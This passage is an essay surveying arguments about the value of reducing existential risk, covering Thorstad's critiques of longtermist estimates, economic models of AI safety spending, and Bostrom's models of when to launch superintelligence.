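Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists have often reached their numbers by leaving things out.

The first alleged mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the total risk over all centuries. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this calculation works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be around two in a million per century, which is about 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is today. People today also have little control over risks in the distant future.

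This is a good objection to multiplying a cut in this century's risk by the number of lives that *could* follow. It does not apply to someone who has already reduced that number to allow for later risks, as a proper estimate of expected lives should. The dispute is then about how large those later risks are.

Another alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, the risks that a project leaves untouched. Preventing a pandemic achieves less if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. Thorstad's example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts biological risk by one per cent. They estimated the frequency of biological catastrophes in three ways, which gave costs from about 13 cents to $1,600 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumed a total risk of 20 per cent per century and counted only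 the reduction in this century's risk. The costs rose to between $250 and $3.1 million, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1 per cent, only one of the three methods gave a cost below $100.

Both corrections depend on risk continuing. If the danger will end soon, there is little background risk to account for, and surviving this century secures most of the future. Thorstad mostly sets that possibility aside in this paper.

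His third objection, that longtermists neglect population trends, applies even in a safe world. People who estimate the number of future lives often assume that the population will stay near the maximum that space and resources can support. But birth rates have been falling for decades, and people in most rich countries have too few children to replace themselves. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that the average will eventually settle at 1.66 children per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurred. With 25 billion future lives, AI safety would be about as good as bed nets under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions.

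Birth rates could recover if groups with large families came to make up more of the population, or if technology made raising children easier. Thorstad doubts both. Fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. Still, a small error in the long-run birth rate would make a projection over thousands of years badly wrong. If the average were slightly above replacement, the population would grow instead of shrinking.

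Population trends also matter if humanity settles space. Thorstad takes a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a project to prevent extinction does more good than a health programme of the same cost if later extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. If settlers spend 1,000 years filling each new planet before moving on, as Thorstad then supposes, the threshold drops to about 0.15 per cent per century.

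Advanced AI could change these trends, because digital minds might multiply as fast as resources allowed. Someone who expects gradual change has less reason to count on such rapid growth, and so has more reason to take the low projections seriously.

### Reasons for risk to fall without AI

Some critics think the Simple Model is wrong to treat permanently high risk as the default. If we don't know how dangerous the world is, surviving for a long time is evidence that it is fairly safe. Suppose the risk is the same in every century and is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. We should then put the risk this century at about 10 per cent. People living ten centuries from now should put theirs at about 2 per cent, because humanity would probably have died out by then if the risk were 20 per cent.

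This makes the expected future much longer, at about 500 centuries, but it doesn't make reducing risk more valuable. In the Simple Model, a 10 per cent cut in risk is worth a tenth of a century in both the dangerous world and the safe one, so that is also its expected value. The longtermist case needs the same world to be dangerous now and safe later. A participant in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* warns against double counting by taking credit for averting the high risk of one world and securing the long future of another.

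Ord expects such a world because he thinks humanity will become wiser, developing virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies in *High risk, low reward* that Ord says little about why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. He uses unity as an example. A world government would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China. Safety might therefore be up to 20 times as important to a world government, which is far less than the pessimist needs. On patience, he notes that some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

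The argument about unity seems to overlook that a world government would also have no foreign rivals, and so less reason to build dangerous weapons. That could reduce risk by much more than a factor of 20. But the forecast would then depend on whether the great powers will stop competing, and a general rise in wisdom is weak evidence that they will.

A more precise argument comes from economics. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that we may be in a time of perils because we are rich enough to build technologies that could destroy us but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. His model divides the economy into a sector that produces consumption goods, *C*, and one that produces safety, *H*. Output in each depends on its technology and its number of workers. With *δ*, *ε* and *β* as constants,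 the risk at any time is

*risk = δCᵋ/Hᵝ*

As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose if humanity dies out, so it makes sense to move workers and researchers into safety. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough, and consumption doesn't raise risk much faster than safety spending lowers it, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero, giving humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed it for pollution too.

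Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but has several doubts. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry pessimists most, from AI and engineered diseases, come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes research into deflecting asteroids because people could also use it to steer asteroids towards Earth. And Aschenbrenner's result assumes that society divides its resources in the best way. But each country pays the full cost of its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little on them.

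Later versions of the model deal with some of this. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) let technology create or reduce risk. They find that faster progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. They say this may not hold if policy is bad enough, or if speeding up adds enough risk of its own. According to the abstract of a newer version, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

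Two objections to the original model seem important here, both from the Forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, argues that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Another participant asks what would happen if growth stopped for 1,000 years. In the original model, humanity would face the same risk throughout. But if the danger comes mainly from new inventions, risk should drop almost to zero once invention stops, and faster growth would bring the same dangerous inventions sooner, with less time to prepare for each.

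The growth models show that wealth and safety could rise together in a well-run world. They are weaker evidence that competing governments will run the world that well, or will do so within a century or two.

Settling space is the last route to lower risk that Thorstad examines. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk at only one in 10,000 per century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars too, and people determined to kill everyone with a virus might send it there as well. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they are probably many centuries away, which is too late to keep the dangerous period short.

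### Why aligned AI might end the danger

Thorstad expressly leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils. In a footnote, he gives the example of a single entity, able to manage existential risks, taking control of civilisation, and says that the questions are too difficult to address in one paper. So even if all his other arguments succeed, someone who expects aligned AI to make the world safe can still think that reducing risk today has astronomical value. But that view depends on the forecast being right, or at least reasonably likely.

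AI could make the world safe in several ways. It could improve defences, for instance with cheap devices that detect and destroy dangerous germs everywhere. It could also make people rich enough to survive natural disasters or a nuclear winter, and allow small communities to produce everything they need, so that a few survivors could rebuild. Aligned AI systems could stop hostile ones from gaining power. They could also speed up the settlement of space, and colonies there would offer better protection once hostile AI was no longer a threat.

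The most ambitious possibility is permanent political stability. A participant in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* imagines AI police enforcing a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. On this view, the world may pass through many unstable arrangements, but once it reaches a stable one it will stay there. The participant thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a safe and stable state. If so, the expected future is at least half as long as it would be if safety were certain.

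Reducing risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent means dividing it by 2,000, which may sound implausible. Another participant replies that engineers often reduce the chance of failure by that much, as they have with aircraft. But engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, and nobody could study an extinction afterwards. An aligned AI would therefore have to anticipate new dangers well enough to prevent each one the first time.

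Bernard divides the claim that aligned AI would make the world safe into five premises. The AI must be able to deal with the other existential risks, and it must prevent anyone from building a misaligned AI later. It must remain aligned indefinitely. It must never come under the control of a malicious person or group. And no unknown danger must destroy humanity before anyone finds a way to stop it.

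Each of these could fail. Developers might have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it aligned, which could leave it too weak to remove the other risks. Attack might remain easier than defence, so preventing engineered pandemics would require more surveillance than people would accept. AI could speed up the discovery of new technologies, some of which could be dangerous in ways nobody has thought of. New dangers should eventually stop appearing if there is a limit to what anyone can invent, but otherwise each century might bring another.

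Conflict between powers with advanced AI is a particular problem, because "aligned" often means only that an AI does what its developers or owners want. If rival governments have such systems, each AI could help its own side prepare for war. Bernard suggests that war between great powers may be harder for AI to prevent than natural disasters, and that AI could make such a war more likely by speeding up arms races. Shulman's point about fear of conquest also applies, since a government that expects its rivals to use AI for new weapons has a strong reason to do the same.

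A single dominant power would remove that pressure, but it would need the ability to stop anyone from challenging it. A dictator could use the same ability to rule forever, which would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. A safe future therefore requires a power strong enough to keep the peace and a way to prevent its misuse, and both must last for thousands of centuries.

In a reply to readers, Bernard wrote that he was least confident in the claim that AI would greatly reduce risk and keep it low. He thought the least plausible premise was that there are no unknown dangers. If each of the five premises had a 75 per cent chance of being true, Bernard's illustrative figure, the chance that all are true would be 24 per cent, or higher if they are correlated. Even a 24 per cent chance that risk falls to 0.01 per cent after two dangerous centuries would make a 10 per cent cut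 in this century's risk worth about 38 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if risk never falls. Some longtermists say that even a tiny chance would be enough, but in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad objects to giving bold claims a meaningful probability without extensive argument.

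## The case from the lives of people alive today

Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within a few decades can want to prevent that for the sake of people alive today, without having any view about the distant future. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that this simpler concern leads to nearly the same work as longtermism and is usually more persuasive.

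### A price to beat

Alexander cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated a 10 per cent chance that world-transforming AI would arrive by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2052. If that AI is hostile, it could kill most people now under 50, along with everyone they know. Other existential risks could also kill people alive today, since most projects on pandemics and nuclear war aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

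Alexander calculates that, with 7 billion people alive, a one in a million chance of preventing extinction is worth 7,000 lives. The charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, could save that many for about $30 million. He thinks the same money spent on existential risk could probably reduce it by much more than one in a million, and adds that nobody can reliably calculate such small reductions.

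This means that risk work compares favorably if it can lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point for less than $30 billion, or by a full point for less than $300 billion. Whether it can is an empirical question, and Alexander offers his impression rather than an estimate.

Alexander does describe a case in which the two outlooks would lead to different choices. Suppose a donor could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only living people, whereas a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. Alexander thinks such choices almost never come up, because nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty. But a donor faces the same choice on a smaller scale when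 deciding whether to spend a few thousand dollars on bed nets or on preventing a catastrophe.

In a reply to the essay, MacAskill agreed that global catastrophes would deserve far more attention even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he called the agreement between the two outlooks "a very fragile state of affairs", which could end as more money reached the field or the evidence changed. For example, he wrote, AI progress might slow considerably over the following decade, so that near-term risk no longer seemed so high. People who had joined because they feared for their lives would then move on, whereas longtermists would look for the next best way to help future generations. AI progress hasn't slowed since 2022, but his point still applies to anyone who might change their forecast.

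### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue from the interests of people alive today, using the methods that American agencies already use to assess safety rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5 per cent estimate for full-scale nuclear war, which gives a total risk of about 17 per cent per century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

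Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, arms control, AI safety research, and a network to check wastewater for new pathogens. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2021, and its main figure was $11.8 million. The calculation then runs as follows:

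1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so cutting its probability by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. The benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut and less cautious assumptions about discounting and the value of a life, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

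The weakest step is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit our present evidence, and suggest that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That seems plausible, but it isn't a measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would fail the test if it lowered risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

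Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks like Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, it would be worth spending $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. This part of the case doesn't depend on forecasts about AI or extinction.

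### Where this stops short of longtermism

A government that followed this advice would spend less in total than a longtermist one. It would give more weight to nuclear war, because Ord thinks a full-scale war is about 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. It would also have little reason to build refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild, since these would save only a tiny fraction of the people now alive. Participants in the discussion of Alexander's essay add that someone who counts only present deaths would see no special importance in saving the last 1 per cent of the population, and would have less interest in keeping risk low for ever.

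Shulman and Thornley argue that these differences would have only a small effect on existential risk, because the best safety measures pass the ordinary test anyway and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10 per cent chance that an escape leads to existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the chance of escape removes 0.5 percentage points. Monitoring that halves the chance of escalation would remove 0.5 points by itself, but only 0.25 after the first measure is in place. Governments could pay for refuges to the extent that citizens care about the distant future. If each American were willing to give $5 annually, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

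Their other reason for preferring the ordinary test is that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and no democracy would keep such a policy.

Ord rejected this in a published comment. He wrote that many moral views treat ending humanity as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice. Someone might feel bound to continue a partnership between generations that goes back to the first humans. Someone else might think that all people matter equally whenever they live, but that there are limits to what a government can force anyone to give up for others. Ord also pointed out that his own long-term target for spending on existential risk, 1 per cent of world output, is hardly extreme.

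The reply was that the objection applies only to the argument from the enormous number of possible future people. The other views may avoid overshooting, but a government can't use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. This seems right about budgeting, but it doesn't show that longtermists must overshoot. Ord's target is also further from the Shulman and Thornley programme than it looks, because the programme would spend $400 billion over ten years, which is less than 0.2 per cent of American output a year.

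### A share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP by limiting their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high. The comparison is only suggestive, and Jones says there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount to give up.

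The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income each year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

To make that allowance, Jones builds a model in which a typical person chooses between consumption and safety, and a single extinction risk strikes at the end of a dangerous period. If *x* is spending, the risk is

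*δ(x) = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φe^(−αx)*

Here *δ₀* is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* is how quickly money removes that share. In the main case, the risk is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The main case also assumes that the danger lasts ten years and gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the optimal spending Jones calculates, with one assumption changed at a time.

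| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger lasts 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third.

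The best amount to spend is zero in the cases that combine low risk with ineffective spending. In the model, spending is worthwhile only if *ξ × T × W* is greater than 1. *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the length of the dangerous period in years, and *W* is the value of avoiding all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, or the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would fall below 1.

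Even the main case looks doubtful, because the model seems to overstate the benefits by a factor of ten. Spending a year's GDP halves a risk that is worth 0.6 years of GDP to avoid, so the benefit is only 0.3 years of GDP. Spreading the cost over ten years doesn't reduce it, but Jones multiplies by *T* as if it did. A decade of spending at 15.8 per cent of GDP costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. With this corrected, even the first dollars spent would return less than half their cost, so the best level of spending in the main case would be zero.

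But Jones is also very pessimistic about what money can achieve. US GDP is about $28 trillion, so on his assumptions the first $1 trillion would remove about 1.2 per cent of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would remove 1 per cent. If they are right, and the risk is 1 per cent, the first $1 billion would save 33,000 American lives in expectation, worth $330 billion. Per dollar, the two guesses differ by a factor of about 800, which matters far more than anything in the table. Jones's percentages are therefore poor evidence that a country should spend a tenth of its income on AI safety. There is a better case for spending much more than the tiny amounts spent now, because the first projects are likely to be the most effective.

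Hard evidence on effectiveness is scarce. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to compare business as usual with a world in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce risks from AI. On average, the experts thought such efforts would lower the chance of catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI by 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent. That is a large effect, although the paper notes that high risks have more room to fall. The estimate is also a judgement about what the whole world could do together, so it gives little idea of how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk.

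*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans, without considering its incentives to harm or help them. If some misaligned systems would leave people alive, the risk to put into the formula is lower than the risk of misalignment.

### How much risk would be worth taking

Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what to spend on making it safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether anyone should build it. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose between ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year and an AI takeover that could bring growth of 30 per cent or kill everyone. They discount future welfare by 3 per cent a year, so welfare a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as welfare today. The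 results depend mainly on the next few generations, though later ones still count.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Growiec and Prettner represent by a number, *θ*. If *θ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If *θ* is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept is about 45 per cent when *θ* is 1, 0.28 per cent when it is 1.5, and 0.001 per cent when it is 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals behave, but they warn that nobody knows whether such studies are a good guide to gambles with everyone's life. The result can't settle much by itself, because it varies so widely within the usual range of estimates for *θ*.

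They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety, using a *θ* of 1 to be cautious. Removing a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever. If there were also a 10 per cent chance that an initially safe AI would kill everyone 50 years later, the figure would rise to 93.9 per cent. Jones's model does not include this delayed danger. Even if both chances were 1 per cent, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption.

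These sums are less extreme than they sound. When consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, it increases eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it amounts to becoming rich seven years later. The figures are also for removing the danger completely. Growiec and Prettner don't estimate how much safety a given sum would buy, so their results give an upper limit for the right budget but not the budget itself.

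### The next donation

All these economists conclude that society spends too little on preventing catastrophe, but a donor who wants to help living people might still do more good by giving elsewhere. An American agency will pay $7 million or more to save one American, whereas a donor can save a life abroad for about $4,000. A project could therefore meet the government's standard and still do a thousand times less good per dollar than bed nets.

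If the Shulman and Thornley programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves at least 5 million people worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. That is excellent value for a government but about 20 times the price of saving a life with bed nets. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000, still four times the price with bed nets. Some parts of the programme are probably much more cost-effective than the average. If the $10 billion for AI lowered the risk by 0.1 points by itself, it would save lives for $2,000 each.

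The next table shows how the cost of saving one living person through AI safety varies with the level of risk, assuming that extinction would kill 8 billion people. The middle column uses Greaves and MacAskill's guess at how much the money achieves, and the last column assumes a tenth of that.

| Risk of extinction from AI | If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | If it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
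| 10% | $125 | $1,250 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 0.01% | $125,000 | $1.25 million |

AI safety is more cost-effective than bed nets if the risk is above about 0.3 per cent on the more hopeful guess, or about 3 per cent on the other. A longtermist doesn't need the risk to pass such a threshold, because with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, AI safety would save a life for about $100 even under the worst combination in the table.

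Some effective altruists estimate that work to improve the lives of farmed animals does about ten times as much good per dollar as bed nets, though this depends heavily on how they weigh the suffering of a chicken against the death of a person. To do better than that, work on AI risk would have to save a life for less than about $400, and even on the hopeful guess this would require the risk from AI to be above 3 per cent. Counting animals also complicates the value of preventing extinction. A participant in the same discussion points out that the end of humanity might not reduce total welfare much in the short term if most farmed and wild animals have lives worse than no life at all.

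The comparison also becomes less favourable to AI safety as the field grows. Suppose the first $1 billion removes 1 per cent of the risk and the twentieth removes 0.1 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should then support AI safety at first but switch to bed nets well before the twentieth billion. A longtermist would keep giving to AI safety for much longer.

Donors might do better by trying to change what governments do. Suppose a $100 million campaign had a 1 per cent chance of persuading the United States to adopt the whole Shulman and Thornley programme. The campaign would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each, if the government would otherwise have spent the programme's money on something of little value. This may be the best argument that donors should give here next, rather than only that society should spend far more. But campaigners for foreign aid or animal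 welfare can make the same argument, and may have a better record of success.

Someone who doesn't count future people can still make existential risk the top priority, but only if they think the near-term risk is at least a few per cent or that small sums can reduce it a great deal. Alexander may be right that people who count future lives and people who don't agree about which dangers are worth worrying about, but they are much less likely to agree about where to spend another million once 99 million has been spent.

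### Soon matters more than long

If we care only about people alive today, the date of a catastrophe matters as well as its size. If it came 60 years from now, most people who are over 30 today would already have died of something else, and the survivors would have fewer years left to lose. People born in the meantime would be in danger too, but this view leaves them out. On this view, someone who expects dangerous AI in 2035 therefore has a much stronger reason to act than someone who expects it in 2085, whereas for a longtermist the stakes are about the same at either date.

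The length of the future hardly matters to this case. If humanity were certain to die out in 2200, preventing extinction in 2035 would still give nearly everyone alive the rest of their lives. Moving from the two-outcome forecast to the continuing-risk forecast can make the gain that longtermists count from preventing extinction billions of times smaller. For living people, a further 20 per cent risk of extinction spread over the following century would reduce the gain by perhaps a tenth, because most of them would die of other causes first.

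Very high risk can still weaken people's motives to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that the threat of human extinction makes people more impatient, because it gives them less reason to invest in a future that may never come. Parents can partly offset the risk of their own deaths by having children who will outlive them, but this does not help if everyone dies at once. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why humanity neglects such dangers, though it gives no reason to think the neglect is wise.

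The mixed-survival forecast changes little for people who would die in an AI takeover, since they would not benefit from an excellent AI civilisation afterwards. It matters more if the AI would keep them alive. The forecast of gradual change weakens this case most. If the risk from AI is 0.01 per cent, AI safety costs at least $125,000 per life in the table above, and a donor should choose bed nets. Pandemics would remain a threat, but if $250 billion removed 1 per cent of Ord's 1 in 30 risk, saving each living person from extinction would cost roughly $94,000. Preventing smaller outbreaks would add to the benefit, and a government could still have good reason to pay, but this would probably not be enough for a donor who can save a life for $4,000.

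## Why people alive today might gain more from faster AI than from lower risk

The argument based on people alive today has so far counted only the lives that AI might end. But all of those people would die anyway, most of them from disease and old age, and the two-outcome forecast includes the hope that aligned AI would prevent such deaths. Someone who accepts that forecast and cares only about people alive today therefore has a reason to want advanced AI sooner, even at some extra risk.

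In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk the possible gains to people alive today could justify. He compares developing AI to dangerous heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, because a patient who refuses the operation is also in danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

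### The break-even risk

In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent a year and gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

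*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%*

If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33.3 per cent. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk would rise to 66.7 per cent in this case and to 98.6 per cent in the case with the longer lifespan.

Almost nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, because people who decline to launch today can still launch later. Bostrom told a reader that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" based on this model. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy.

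### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for delay. People have a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year before the launch, which again gives them 40 years on average, and safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile while a year of research protects people from more danger than the year itself exposes them to. If *s* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

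*0.971/(1 + 40s)*

If the risk starts below that level, the best time is now. The table shows this threshold alongside the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
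| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting for it achieves little, and if research reduces it very quickly, a short delay is enough.

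The constant death rate overstates the harm of delay. At 2.5 per cent a year, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die next year, but the actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent. The average person has 40 years left, but most deaths come late in life, so far fewer than one person in 40 dies each year. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, using a death rate of 0.8 to 1 per cent in the same model raises the best delay from eight months to about nine to eleven years. This doesn't affect the 97 per cent figure, but Bostrom's later models mostly keep the constant rate, so the delays they recommend are probably too short.

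### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes what people want from their future. The next table adds each change to the ones above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
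| Life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting future years favours delaying the launch of AI because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. With no safety progress, the break-even risk then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

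The last change is there because few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends immediately. An extra decade seems to matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Even in this more cautious version, the best time to launch comes while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time is when it reaches about 21 per cent. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best time is when it reaches 48 per cent.

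### A pause once the system exists

Researchers may learn much more about safety once they can study the system they intend to release. Bostrom therefore divides the wait before release into the time until anyone can build superintelligence and a possible pause afterwards. In his examples, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for the following five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

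If the system were ready today and the middle rate were 5 per cent, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for a risk of 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80 per cent or more. Each pause ends exactly when research is assumed to slow down. The recommendation of a short pause therefore depends on a guess, which nobody has yet been able to test, about how soon researchers would run out of good ideas.

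A planner who could also speed up the technology would often do so. Bostrom's slogan for developing AI quickly and then pausing before launch is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose superintelligence is ten years away, the risk starts at 20 per cent, and ordinary research lowers it by 5 per cent a year. In the model, the best plan would be to get the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, 8.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have been ready.

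If researchers can test an AI's safety before launch, the best plan is to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. Bostrom imagines that the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 per cent, and that researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. In one example, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing makes people better off in expectation in both examples, but only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on a bad result.

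Medical progress would also justify a longer wait. If people were confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people alive now could expect to live to see the launch. If weaker AI made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons, more people would die during the wait and the best pause would be shorter.

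### The old, the sick and the poor

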